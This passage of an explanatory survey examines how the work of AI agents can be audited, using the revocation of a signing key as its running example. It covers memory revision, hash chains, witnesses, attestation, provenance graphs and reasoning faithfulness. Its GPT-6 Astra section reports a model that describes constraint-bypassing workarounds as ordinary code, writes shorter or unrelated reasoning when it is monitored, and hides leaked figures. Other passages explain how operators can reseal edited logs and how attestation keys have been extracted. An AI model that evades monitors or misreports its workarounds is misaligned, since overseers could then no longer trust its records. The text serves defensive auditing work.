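The result on false premises is the most worrying for handoffs, because a task such as "no service uses K1, so revoke it" contains one. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually recognised that a belief was outdated when asked about it, went along with most requests that assumed the belief was true.

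Retrieving the new evidence was often not enough. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, retrieved it for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but still failed on 99.0% of those. The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. It recalled three entries for comparison, and these included the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

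CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes that decision when new evidence arrives. It looks for older entries that the change might affect, including entries on other subjects. A model then decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one, or mark it as unresolved. The agent can later answer questions using only entries that are still active. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the system still failed most ordinary requests.

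The test covers personal circumstances, not technical findings, and models released since then may do better. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one case, the user finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could just be travelling.

### When nobody recorded the link

An agent would have to infer less if the store recorded what each conclusion depends on. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a setting close to K1. Over many simulated sessions, an agent checks objects such as software libraries and publishes them on request. A library passes only if everything it depends on passes, including the key behind it. Later a notice arrives that the key has been revoked, but it doesn't mention the library. The agent's memory still contains "the library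 passed", which was true when the agent wrote it.

When its memory held separate facts, an agent running gpt-6-luna published 844 (62%) of the 1,364 objects that had failed because of something they depended on. The researchers' system, Tether, adds to each verdict the exact versions it rests on. Before the agent reads a verdict, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and checks the object again. With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 objects and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. However, Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that still held, because something they rested on had a newer version.

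Withdrawing every earlier verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. This cruder method requires no links, so it may suit a small store where failures are rare.

A program can easily find the work affected by a wrong finding if it has the links between statements and the entries they depend on. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a program that had the true dependencies found every affected statement in less than a microsecond per query. Getting the links is much harder, because people and agents often don't state them. In the shared-memory experiment in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents running Qwen models never declared that a statement depended on another entry.

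Tether did best when the user stated the dependencies in the same message that asked for the check. When the user stated them in an earlier session, Tether recorded 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the objects it should have held back. When they came in a later session, Tether recorded 66% of the links and the agent published 22.1% of those objects. The agent published 1 of 370 such objects when every link was in place, compared with 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also did not record some of the failures themselves, and it published 30% of the objects it should have held back even when the user stated everything together.

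As with labels for untrusted material, the harness could treat everything an agent opened as a source for what it wrote next, but a change to any one file would then withdraw dozens of unrelated conclusions. Asking the agent to name its reasons gives fewer and more useful links, but it takes extra work for every finding, including those that nobody will use again. In Tether's tests, an unneeded link led only to an unnecessary check, whereas a missing one left an outdated verdict in use. It therefore makes sense to record more links for findings that support risky actions than for the rest.

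A model can also look for missing links after a change. In *TRACE* (2026), one step picks out older statements that the new evidence might invalidate, and a second checks each against the original observations before withdrawing any. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgements of this kind lead to missed or unnecessary revisions.

Wang and colleagues advise an agent to verify everything when links may be missing and even one unsafe publication would be unacceptable. The same applies to revoking K1, so B should search the current files and look at the receiving systems' logs again just before it revokes the key, however carefully the agents have recorded their reasons.

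## Showing that a record was not altered or cut short

Suppose the company revokes K1 even though agent B has recorded that the refunds service still uses it. Refunds stop, and a customer asks to see the log. The company, which operates the agents, now has a reason to remove B's entry. Write permissions may keep the agents from editing the log, but they don't stop the company that sets them. Engineers use cryptographic hashes to make this kind of change detectable.

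### A chain of fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both a record and the fingerprint before it:

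h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1))

Here r_i is record i, H is the hash function and h_i is the fingerprint of record i. The first record has no predecessor, so h_0 is a fixed value. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the latest fingerprint depends on every record in the log.

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy rule shows the steps. A number stands for the text of each record. Multiply it by 3, add 7 times the previous fingerprint and keep the last two digits. With h_0 = 0, the first fingerprint is 3 × 14 + 7 × 0 = 42. The second calculation gives 3 × 45 + 7 × 42 = 429, so the fingerprint is 29. (The toy rule has only 100 possible results, so it would protect nothing in practice.)

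| Record | Number | Original chain | Record 2 edited | Record 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A searched 36 files and did not find K1 | 14 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 2. B found that the refunds service uses K1 | 45 | 29 | 77 | – |
| 3. Security approved the revocation | 73 | 22 | 58 | 13 |
| 4. B revoked K1 | 54 | 16 | 68 | 53 |

If the operator changes record 2 to "the refunds service does not use K1", its number becomes 61. A customer who recomputes the chain gets 77 for record 2, but the file contains 29. If the operator also replaces the 29 with 77, the later records no longer match, because record 3 then needs 58 instead of 22, and record 4 needs 68 instead of 16.

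But an operator who controls the whole file can recompute all the fingerprints. The last column shows the chain after the operator has deleted record 2 and recomputed the fingerprints of the records after it. The file now has three records and every link is correct, so the deletion can't be detected from the file alone.

The open-source package *halo-record*, by Brian Kuan, uses such a chain. It runs inside an agent and adds a record for every tool call, model call, data access and approval. It computes each fingerprint by applying SHA-256 to the record and the previous fingerprint, after putting the fields into a standard form so that programs that order them differently get the same result. For the first record, the previous fingerprint is set to 64 zeros.

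The calculation needs no secret, so a customer can check the log without a key or the vendor's permission. For the same reason, the vendor can redo the calculation. The project's README advertises "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", but also states that an operator can delete a bad day's records and reseal the chain.

### What a witness can and cannot see

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Suppose a witness stored a count of 4 and the fingerprint 16 before the deletion. The operator's new file has 3 records and the fingerprint 53, so neither value matches. The operator could add a harmless fourth record to restore the count, but the fingerprint still wouldn't match.

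A witness also makes it possible to detect that a log has been cut short. If the operator removes only record 4, the first three records still form a valid chain. The developer of *arcaeon ledger*, a similar tool, warns that a chain alone can't reveal this. The stored count of 4 reveals it, because only three records remain. When the log has grown to 500 records, a customer can still compare the fingerprint of record 4 with the stored 16.

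The protection covers only records made before the last fingerprint the witness received. If the witness last received a fingerprint after record 1, the operator could delete record 2 and recompute the later fingerprints before sending the next one. Sending fingerprints more often leaves less time for this. The operator could also agree to send one just before any risky action. B's warning about the refunds service would then be covered before anyone had a reason to hide it.

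Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (August 2026) notes that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the customer. Kuan hopes to fund his project by hosting a witness as a paid service. He told the outlet that vendors voluntarily adopt such a log because it "closes deals", though he has a commercial interest in saying so. He also said that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

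A witness can't detect an event that nobody recorded. If B revoked K1 through a command shell that the recorder wasn't connected to, the log would still match the witness's record, and neither would include the revocation. The halo-record README calls the result of its witness check a "completeness verdict", but the verdict covers only records that reached the chain. An investigator would need a second source, such as the key system's own log, to notice a revocation with no matching record. halo-record can import records from other tools' logs and label them with their source, but the chain protects them only after import.

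Microsoft warns that the audit trail of its AGT toolkit records what an agent attempted, not the outcome. An entry showing that the toolkit allowed B to revoke K1 therefore doesn't prove that the key stopped working.

An operator could also keep two logs, each valid on its own, and show B the one with record 2 and the customer the one without it. The software package *Witness* (2025) defends other kinds of public logs against this. It checks that a log has only grown since the last visit, then adds the witness's own signature to the log's current state. This protects readers who accept only states with that signature. halo-record's witness receives only a count and a fingerprint, so it can't check by itself that a new state extends the old one, and someone with the file has to do so.

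### Who should sign the records

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote it, because anyone can invent four records and compute a valid chain for them. A digital signature can link a record to its author. The signer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and computes the signature from the record and the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature fits that exact record. K1 works in the same way, and anyone who copies the private key can forge signatures here too.

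The component that executes the tool calls should hold the signing key, and the agent should have no access to it. If agent A held the key, it could sign "I searched all 40 files" after searching 36, and the signature would be valid. An attacker who misled A with a planted instruction could also get false records signed. The component that ran the searches has the actual requests and results, so its signed record would list 36 files.

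This arrangement protects the log from the agent but not from the operator, who usually runs that component. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the documentation of a gateway for tool calls, points out that anyone who holds a signing key in ordinary software can construct a valid log afterwards. The company could delete record 2, recompute the chain and sign the three remaining records. To rule this out, the company needs a witness or a signing key that it can't access.

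### Checking one entry without reading the log

A customer checking record 2 against the latest fingerprint of a hash chain also needs every later record. In a log with a million entries, this is slow, and it would expose other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining fingerprints in pairs and repeating this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains.

The example below uses eight entries and the toy rule again, with 3 times the left fingerprint plus 7 times the right one.

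| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 41, 83, 27, 64, 39, 52, 76 |
| Pairs | 23, 38, 65, 88 |
| Groups of four | 35, 11 |
| Root | 82 |

Suppose entry 8 records that B revoked K1, and the customer wants to know whether it is in the log. The customer already has the root, 82, from a witness. The operator sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three fingerprints 52, 65 and 35. The customer computes the fingerprint of the entry, 76, and works upwards:

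1. 3 × 52 + 7 × 76 = 688, which gives 88.
2. 3 × 65 + 7 × 88 = 811, which gives 11.
3. 3 × 35 + 7 × 11 = 182, which gives 82.

The result matches the root. If the operator had altered the entry so that its fingerprint was 72, the three steps would have given 60, 15 and 10. The customer never sees the text of the other seven entries.

The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, since each extra fingerprint doubles the number of entries it can cover. For a million entries, 20 fingerprints are enough, and with SHA-256 they take up 640 bytes.

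The customer can't use an inclusion proof for the revocation to check whether the log ever contained B's warning. An operator can also rebuild the whole tree, as it can recompute a chain. The documentation of *quipu-core 0.2.0*, a storage program for audit logs, describes an insider who deletes everything and builds a new, consistent tree. Its remedy is to sign the root and the number of records at intervals and let the operator export the signed values to an outside party.

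### The IETF's receipts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general design for outside logs in June 2026. Its working group on the subject is called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check without contacting the service. The paper's sample proof, like the one above, contains three hashes for a log of eight entries.

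Birkholz and colleagues wrote the design for software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components, but it works for any kind of statement. A signed finding about K1 could get a receipt too, though they acknowledge that a receipt shows only that the issuer made the statement, not that it is true. Issuers can also choose which statements to register, so the design's guidance is that readers shouldn't accept a statement without a receipt from a service the reader trusts. The security team could follow this advice by refusing to consider a revocation request until the findings behind it have receipts, but it still wouldn't learn of a finding that the company chose to leave out.

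The IETF has made more progress on the general design than on records for agents. In late November 2026, its *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the architecture as a Proposed Standard and a set of programming interfaces as in final editing. A specification for one type of receipt was due for review on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related documents, many of them proposals for recording the actions, sessions or refusals of AI agents. These are mostly individual submissions that the working group has not adopted. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), one proposal for agent records, lists several competitors that differ on whether to sign every record, link it to the one before or involve an independent custodian. A company that picks one of these formats now may have to change it later.

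### Proving which software ran

A valid signature doesn't show which program used the key, so the operator could have replaced the gateway with a version that leaves inconvenient calls out of the record. Attestation addresses this with special processors. Siddique (2026) explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that these processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator can't read or change. The processor also signs a report containing a fingerprint of the program, and anyone can check that signature against the chip maker's published keys.

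TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for records backed by such reports. It is unrelated to the memory-revision method of the same name. In August 2026, OPAQUE contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. OPAQUE sells this kind of protected computing and employs Siddique. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop TRACE.

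AgenTrust's gateway, cMCP, is the reference implementation. With suitable hardware, it works like this:

1. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway instead of directly to the tool.
2. At startup, the gateway computes a fingerprint of its own code, rules and settings, and the processor includes it in a signed report.
3. The gateway checks each call against the rules and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
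4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with a key that, according to AgenTrust, never leaves the sealed area.
5. A customer checks the signature and the chain, and compares the fingerprints of the program and the rules with the approved ones.

The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) also contains the model's name, the number of tool calls and a fingerprint of their log. For K1, such a record could show that the approved rules were in force and that the gateway allowed one revocation. If the operator deleted one call from the session's log, the count and the fingerprint would no longer match it. But the operator could withhold the session's entire record, and a customer who didn't know about the session wouldn't notice that the record was missing. Siddique wrote in July 2026 that work on registering each record in a public log was still in progress.

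Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with TRACE, "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." In Siddique's narrower account, the evidence covers which tools the agent called, how the rules decided each call and which rules the gateway had loaded, but not yet the tool's own server. If the central secrets store wrongly returned an empty list of keys, a TRACE record could show that A made the request, but not that the answer was correct. Attestation also doesn't show that the rules were sensible.

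The report also describes the program at only one moment. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from the US research nonprofit MITRE, describes checks at launch as well established but continuous checks during operation as "largely undefined". MITRE has published proposals for filling this gap. cMCP repeats its measurement when its rules change, and by default it treats a report as fresh for 24 hours. Meanwhile, an attacker who used a software flaw to take over the running gateway could act under a fingerprint that still looked correct.

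Physical access is a more serious problem for K1. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with a device costing less than $1,000. The attacker has to connect the device to the machine, which a company can do if it owns its servers but normally can't if it rents them from a cloud provider. Attestation therefore protects customers least when the operator they distrust has physical access to the hardware.

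A customer should also check the gateway's settings. cMCP can run on an ordinary computer, but it then produces a signature without hardware proof. Its "advisory" mode logs forbidden calls but lets them through, and its "silent" mode neither logs nor blocks them.

The documentation for the 2026 releases of TRACE and cMCP described both as developer previews and warned that incompatible changes might come before version 1.0. Siddique reports that the AMD and Intel verifiers were tested successfully on real hardware evidence, but the project ran these tests itself. The Linux Foundation's announcement reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which can include many automatic downloads by the same user. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its report after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE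 had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

OPAQUE and Kuan both give away the record format and expect somebody to pay for a trusted party that vouches for the records. Siddique acknowledges that a commercial authority could bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to prevent.

### When a hash replaces the content

A full log of tool calls can contain passwords, customer data and the names of services that depend on K1. For this reason, halo-record stores a hash of each call's inputs and a summary from which it tries to remove sensitive details. According to Help Net Security, it finds these details by matching common patterns for secrets and personal data. A password in a familiar format would probably match, but "refunds still signs with the old key" would not, even though it might help an attacker.

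A hash can also reveal a short or predictable text. An outsider can't reverse SHA-256, but can hash every likely text and compare the results. That takes at most 40 tries if the text is one of 40 service names, and 10,000 if it is a four-digit code. To prevent this, the recorder usually hashes the text together with a salt, a long random value that it stores privately. An outsider without the salt can't check guesses. The contents of a whole chain are much harder to guess than one service name, so the chain's latest fingerprint is safer to give to a witness.

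Replacing content with hashes also makes deletion possible. If a customer asks the company to erase data, the company can delete the original and the salt but keep the hash, so the chain stays valid. As with redaction in a memory store, a dishonest operator could use this to hide evidence. If the company deleted the original of B's warning, an investigator would know that record 2 existed but not what was in it.

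Even a log of hashes shows when the agents were active. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares a transparency service with related storage systems could work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software. A witness that receives a count every hour could also see a burst of activity on the night refunds stopped working.

### What each mechanism proves

The developer of arcaeon ledger writes that "a tamper-evident record of a hallucination is still a hallucination with a checksum." Likewise, no combination of these mechanisms can show that A's original finding about K1 was correct.

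| Mechanism | No alteration | Completeness | Origin | Software environment | Truth of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain held by the operator | Only against someone who can't recompute the chain | No | No | No | No |
| Hash chain with an outside witness | Yes, up to the last stored fingerprint | Of the recorded entries up to that point, but not of events | No | No | No |
| Signature by the component that executes tool calls | Yes, against anyone without the key | No | Yes, a holder of the key signed it | No | No |
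| Merkle inclusion proof, with the root from an outside party | Yes, for the entry checked | No | Only if the entry also has a signature | No | No |
| Attested gateway, as in TRACE | Yes, if the hardware protects the key | Of calls through the gateway in one session, but not of withheld sessions | Yes, a gateway on a genuine chip | Yes, as measured at startup or reload | No |

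## Reconstructing how a conclusion was reached

Even with a complete and unaltered log, an auditor may not be able to tell why agent B revoked K1. In the four-record example, B had found that the refunds service uses the key, the security team approved the revocation, and B went ahead. An auditor investigating the outage may want to know three different things:

- **The sequence of actions:** which files, commands and messages preceded the revocation, and in what order.
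- **The support for the conclusion:** whether the evidence available at the time justified revoking K1.
- **The model's actual reasons:** what led B's model to produce the command that revoked the key.

A good log is enough to establish the sequence of events. The auditor can also compare the evidence with the claim without knowing what B was thinking. Here the support was poor because B's own finding contradicted the claim that nobody used the key. B's actual reasons are much harder to establish. There are several possible explanations, and each would call for a different fix. B may have treated the approval as overriding its warning, assumed that the refunds service had since switched keys, or lost the warning when the harness compacted its context.

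### The K1 decision as a graph

Provenance means the recorded links from a result back to the data, steps and agents that produced it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published a general model for such links, *PROV-DM*, in 2013. It defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or running software, so the term is broader here than "AI agent".

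A thing that changes can appear as several entities. W3C's example is a car that someone drives from Boston to Cambridge: the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be separate entities. In the same way, K1 before the revocation and K1 after it are two entities in this graph:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| A's search (activity) | used | Configuration files, revision 7c1e (entity) |
| A's search | wasAssociatedWith | Agent A |
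| Search output (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | A's search |
| "No service uses K1" (entity) | wasDerivedFrom | Search output |
| Security review (activity) | used | "No service uses K1" |
| Security review | wasAssociatedWith | Security team (agent) |
| Approval (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Security review |
| Revocation (activity) | used | Approval; K1 while valid (entity) |
| Revocation | wasAssociatedWith | Agent B |
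| Agent B | actedOnBehalfOf | The company (agent) |
| K1 after revocation (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Revocation |

The links point back in time, so an auditor can start from the revoked key and follow them to A's search. B's warning is also an entity, so if the security team opened it during the review, the graph gets a "used" link from the review to the warning. That link alone doesn't mean the approval was derived from the warning. W3C compares this to a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Derivation also requires some influence, and the standard doesn't specify how to establish that, so a person or a program has to decide whether the warning influenced the approval.

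The model also lets an auditor compare what happened with what should have happened. The link between an activity and an agent can include a plan, such as the instruction to revoke K1 only after written approval. A set of provenance statements, which W3C calls a bundle, can itself be an entity with its own author and time. A's account of its search and the harness's log of it could be separate bundles, so the auditor would know who made each statement.

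### Adding prompts and responses

W3C's model has no specific terms for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It represents each tool execution and each model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model with its settings, and it generates a response. If a tool depends on a model call, the graph links the two. A developer adds a marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around the model, and the system then captures these items as it runs.

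The intended use is metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics simulation tests options for the next one, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. A preliminary evaluation demonstrated five kinds of query on an imitation of this process, such as tracing a decision back to the first sensor data or following faulty data forward. It shows that the graph can answer such questions, but it doesn't measure how much the answers help.

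For K1, the most useful addition would be the prompt for the model call just before the revocation, because the auditor could use it to check whether B's warning was still in context without trusting anything the model wrote about itself. If the warning is missing from the prompt, it had dropped out of B's context, and the auditor should examine the compaction. If the warning is there, the auditor can rule that explanation out.

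One of the five queries is for "the reasoning behind the decision" and returns the scores, the simulation result and the model's response. An auditor can tell from these what the model received and wrote, but not whether the response contains the actual reason for the decision.

### Rebuilding the graph from a raw log

Many transcripts are plain chronological logs without any such links. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that tries to recover the links afterwards:

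1. The program turns each tool call into an activity and each output it can identify, for example by a filename or web address, into an entity.
2. If a later call mentions one of those identifiers, the program adds a link from the earlier output to that call.
3. It then looks for weaker matches, such as a value or search term that appears in both an earlier result and a later request. It stores these only as candidates.
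4. A language model receives the draft graph and the candidates and proposes changes. The program accepts a change only if it refers to existing items, respects the order of events and fits the graph's format.

The rule in step 2 is that output j gets a link to call i if

identifiers of output j ∩ references in call i ≠ ∅, and j < i

The first condition means that the two sets share at least one item, and the second means that the output came first. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits stay distinguishable in the finished graph.

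If agent B opens `k1-search.txt`, the filename gives an exact link to the search that created the file. If A's search output lists the billing service among the three files with no key setting, and B then asks the central secrets store about "billing", the shared word gives only a candidate link. B could also act on a result without repeating any of its words, which might leave no link at all, so a missing link doesn't prove that an earlier result had no influence.

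The researchers demonstrated the prototype on a physics calculation and on gene data. In the physics case, several independently obtained quantities fed into one intermediate value, which two later calculations used. This structure is hard to see in the chronological log. The researchers have also marked the 234 correct links in 10 logs by hand, but so far they report only that preliminary results are promising.

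*Soei* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, attaches more information to inferred links. Each one includes a confidence value, the version of the method that inferred it and the identifiers of the events it is based on, so an auditor who doubts a link can look up those events directly.

### From a claim back to its evidence

An auditor who wants to judge support usually starts from a claim instead of the beginning of the log. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system for this direction of work. It runs alongside a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, without changing the agent. Ordinary code copies the transcript and converts it into records of messages, tool calls and results. A separate "tracer" agent then groups the records into units of work, such as one command with its output, and groups those units into phases such as inspection or validation. The tracer also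 adds six types of link, shown here with examples from K1:

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| frames | Sets a requirement or context | The instruction to wait for approval frames the revocation. |
| uses | Takes something as input | A's search uses the configuration files. |
| produces | Creates or changes something | A's search produces `k1-search.txt`. |
| informs | Shapes a later analysis or plan | The three files with no key setting inform a search of the secrets store. |
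| checked_by | Connects a result to its test | A's search result is checked by B's comparison with the tool log. |
| supports | Justifies a claim or choice | The search output supports the claim about the files A searched. |

Kim and colleagues tried the system on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned an air-quality dataset and described the typical daily pattern of pollution. A reviewer could follow links from the final claim to the report, tables and plot, and from there to the script that produced them. The graph also showed that the script first failed because an optional software component was missing, and it showed how the agent repaired the script.

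In the other session, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library's existing functions handle missing nodes, added the same protection and ran a second test. Its final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behavior, so a reviewer could see how much of the finished work the tests supported.

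These cases illustrate what a reviewer could do with the graph, but they don't measure whether reviewers find more errors with it than with a plain log. The tracer's links may also be incomplete or wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records visible and describe the graph as an audit aid "rather than a source of truth". They propose testing whether the same session produces the same graph each time.

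Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested how well an agent judges support in a related task, using 2,335 claims with evidence from three fact-checking datasets and hiding the correct answers. The agent correctly identified the relation between claim and evidence for 67.6% of the claims, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It returned 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with contradictory, missing or mixed evidence to their authors, but also 295 of the 900 claims that the evidence supported. Links in a coding transcript may be easier or harder to judge, but an auditor should open the evidence behind any "supports" link that matters.

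### Why identical actions can have different reasons

A good map of the evidence can still leave B's reasons unknown. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can in general recover an agent's reasons faithfully from its saved state, meaning its messages, tool calls and stored values. In their example, an agent investigates failed database connections and checks the listener, the program that accepts connections. In one run it does this because it is working through every layer of the system in order. In another, it has noticed the letters "TNS" in the error message. The tool calls and results are identical. With S for the saved state and I for the agent's intention:

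S(run 1) = S(run 2), but I(run 1) ≠ I(run 2)

A method that uses only S must give the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about at least one.

Vispute and Kadam assume that the full text of every model response is available, and they accept that an auditor may find the reason for a conclusion there. But the response may leave out the model's intention, or include one that was made up afterwards. The wording also varies between runs, so a program can't easily compare thousands of them. Saved tool results also leave out how the agent interpreted them and how that interpretation changed its plan.

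Better prompts could fill some of these gaps, which arise because agents don't write things down consistently. The listener example also depends on the agent not recording what it noticed. If it had written "I noticed TNS in the error" in one run, the two saved states would differ. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that act without comment.

Their remedy is to have the agent record three fields at every step. B's record of the revocation might contain these invented entries:

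| Field | What it records | B's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Why the agent chose the action | Revoke K1 because security has approved. |
| Observation | What the agent concluded from the result | The key system accepted the revocation. |
| Inference | How the conclusion changes what the agent does next | The task is complete. |

The record also keeps each version of the agent's plan, with the step that led to each change. In the database example, the agent planned four checks, found at the second step that one listener was down, and wrote a new plan to investigate that machine. It finally concluded that the machine had run out of memory. The record cites the steps that support this diagnosis and lists the rejected explanations, each with the step that ruled it out. A similar list for K1 could show whether B had considered the refunds service before revoking the key.

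### The objection that these are self-reports

The agent fills in these fields itself, so they contain its own account of its reasons. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may construct a coherent story afterwards or write plausible but empty entries. Their reconciler can confirm that B revoked K1, but not why.

They reply that some structured account is more useful than none, and that medicine and law also rely on self-reports in case notes and written judgments. The comparison is limited, because a court can question a doctor about old notes, but B can't be questioned once its session is over. They also propose testing the reports against behavior. For example, an agent that reports that it intends to rule out a fault in DNS (the system that translates names into network addresses) should then run a DNS check.

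Such a test can show that a report is false, but not that it is true. The command to revoke K1 is consistent with either reason, "security has approved" or "the refunds service has switched keys". Two runs with different actual reasons can produce the same entry, so the listener argument also applies to self-reports.

Recording an intention at the time still has an advantage over asking for one later. If the harness stored B's stated intent before running the revocation, B couldn't adjust the entry to fit the outage. In Vispute and Kadam's sample records, one entry contains both the intent and the tool's output, so a builder would need to ensure the intent is saved first. An auditor could also check the claims in B's stated intent. If B wrote "the refunds service has switched keys", the auditor could look for anything B had read that supported this.

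### What reasoning text can and cannot show

Many models write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the prompt through the reasoning text to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, and the text may still look convincing. The paper uses three conditions:

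- The text is **necessary** if changing it changes the answer.
- It is **sufficient** if it determines the answer.
- It is **complete** if it captures everything in the prompt that mattered to the answer.

Suppose B's reasoning text reads "Security has approved, so I can revoke K1." If B would have revoked the key whatever the text contained, the text wasn't necessary to the decision. If a line in the handoff note calling the approval a formality also influenced B, the text wasn't complete, even though the sentence about security is true.

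*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes studies that have found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in prompts and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model can continue to write reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. But Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well.

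This suggests that an auditor should trust reasoning text more for some steps than for others. B might need to reason in writing to work out which of 40 services depend on one another. It could probably decide to issue a single revocation command without written reasoning, so the text before that command is weaker evidence of how B decided.

An auditor can also test a stated reason by changing the factors cited as decisive and checking whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. *Position* (a 2026 paper on self-consistency, unrelated to the one on concurrency control) describes this test. For B, the auditor could remove the security approval from the prompt. If the model still revoked K1, the approval probably wasn't decisive. However, the result would be evidence of how the model tends to behave, not of what happened in B's original session.

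### Less reasoning to read in GPT-6 Astra

The records of newer models may give auditors less information. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer, usually another model, was less able to tell from the record what the model did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor model received only the reasoning text, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor then answered a question about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. It did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most text lengths when it received only the reasoning text, and it generally did worse when it received everything.

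Most of the decline occurred because the reasoning texts were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap shrank when the researchers compared longer texts of equal length, but it remained in two groups of tests. In these, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the reasoning text seemed unrelated to the change. An auditor can tell from an empty text that something is missing, but not from a rationale like this.

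On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organization, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make the text disproportionately short, so informing an agent about an audit may leave the auditor with less to read.

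OpenAI adds that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitors, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide important reasoning inside unrelated text. However, the shorter texts and unrelated rationales appeared in tests without any instruction to evade.

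When the monitor saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, this was because Astra more often mentioned in its final answers what had influenced them. In another, it was only because Astra hid leaked figures more clumsily. For now, reasoning text adds information that actions alone don't provide, especially when an auditor has to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

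Future designs could reduce the reasoning text further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same parts of the network repeatedly. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not understand a model's reasoning steps at all.

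### Who holds the reasoning text

An auditor can read only the text that somebody kept and is willing to share. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra in production covers its reasoning text as well as its tool calls and results. However, text monitored during a session isn't necessarily stored for a later investigation, and a customer may receive less than the monitor does. The Codex transcripts that Kim and colleagues captured contained reasoning summaries "when present". A summary might leave out B's hesitation about the refunds service, which the auditor would want to see.

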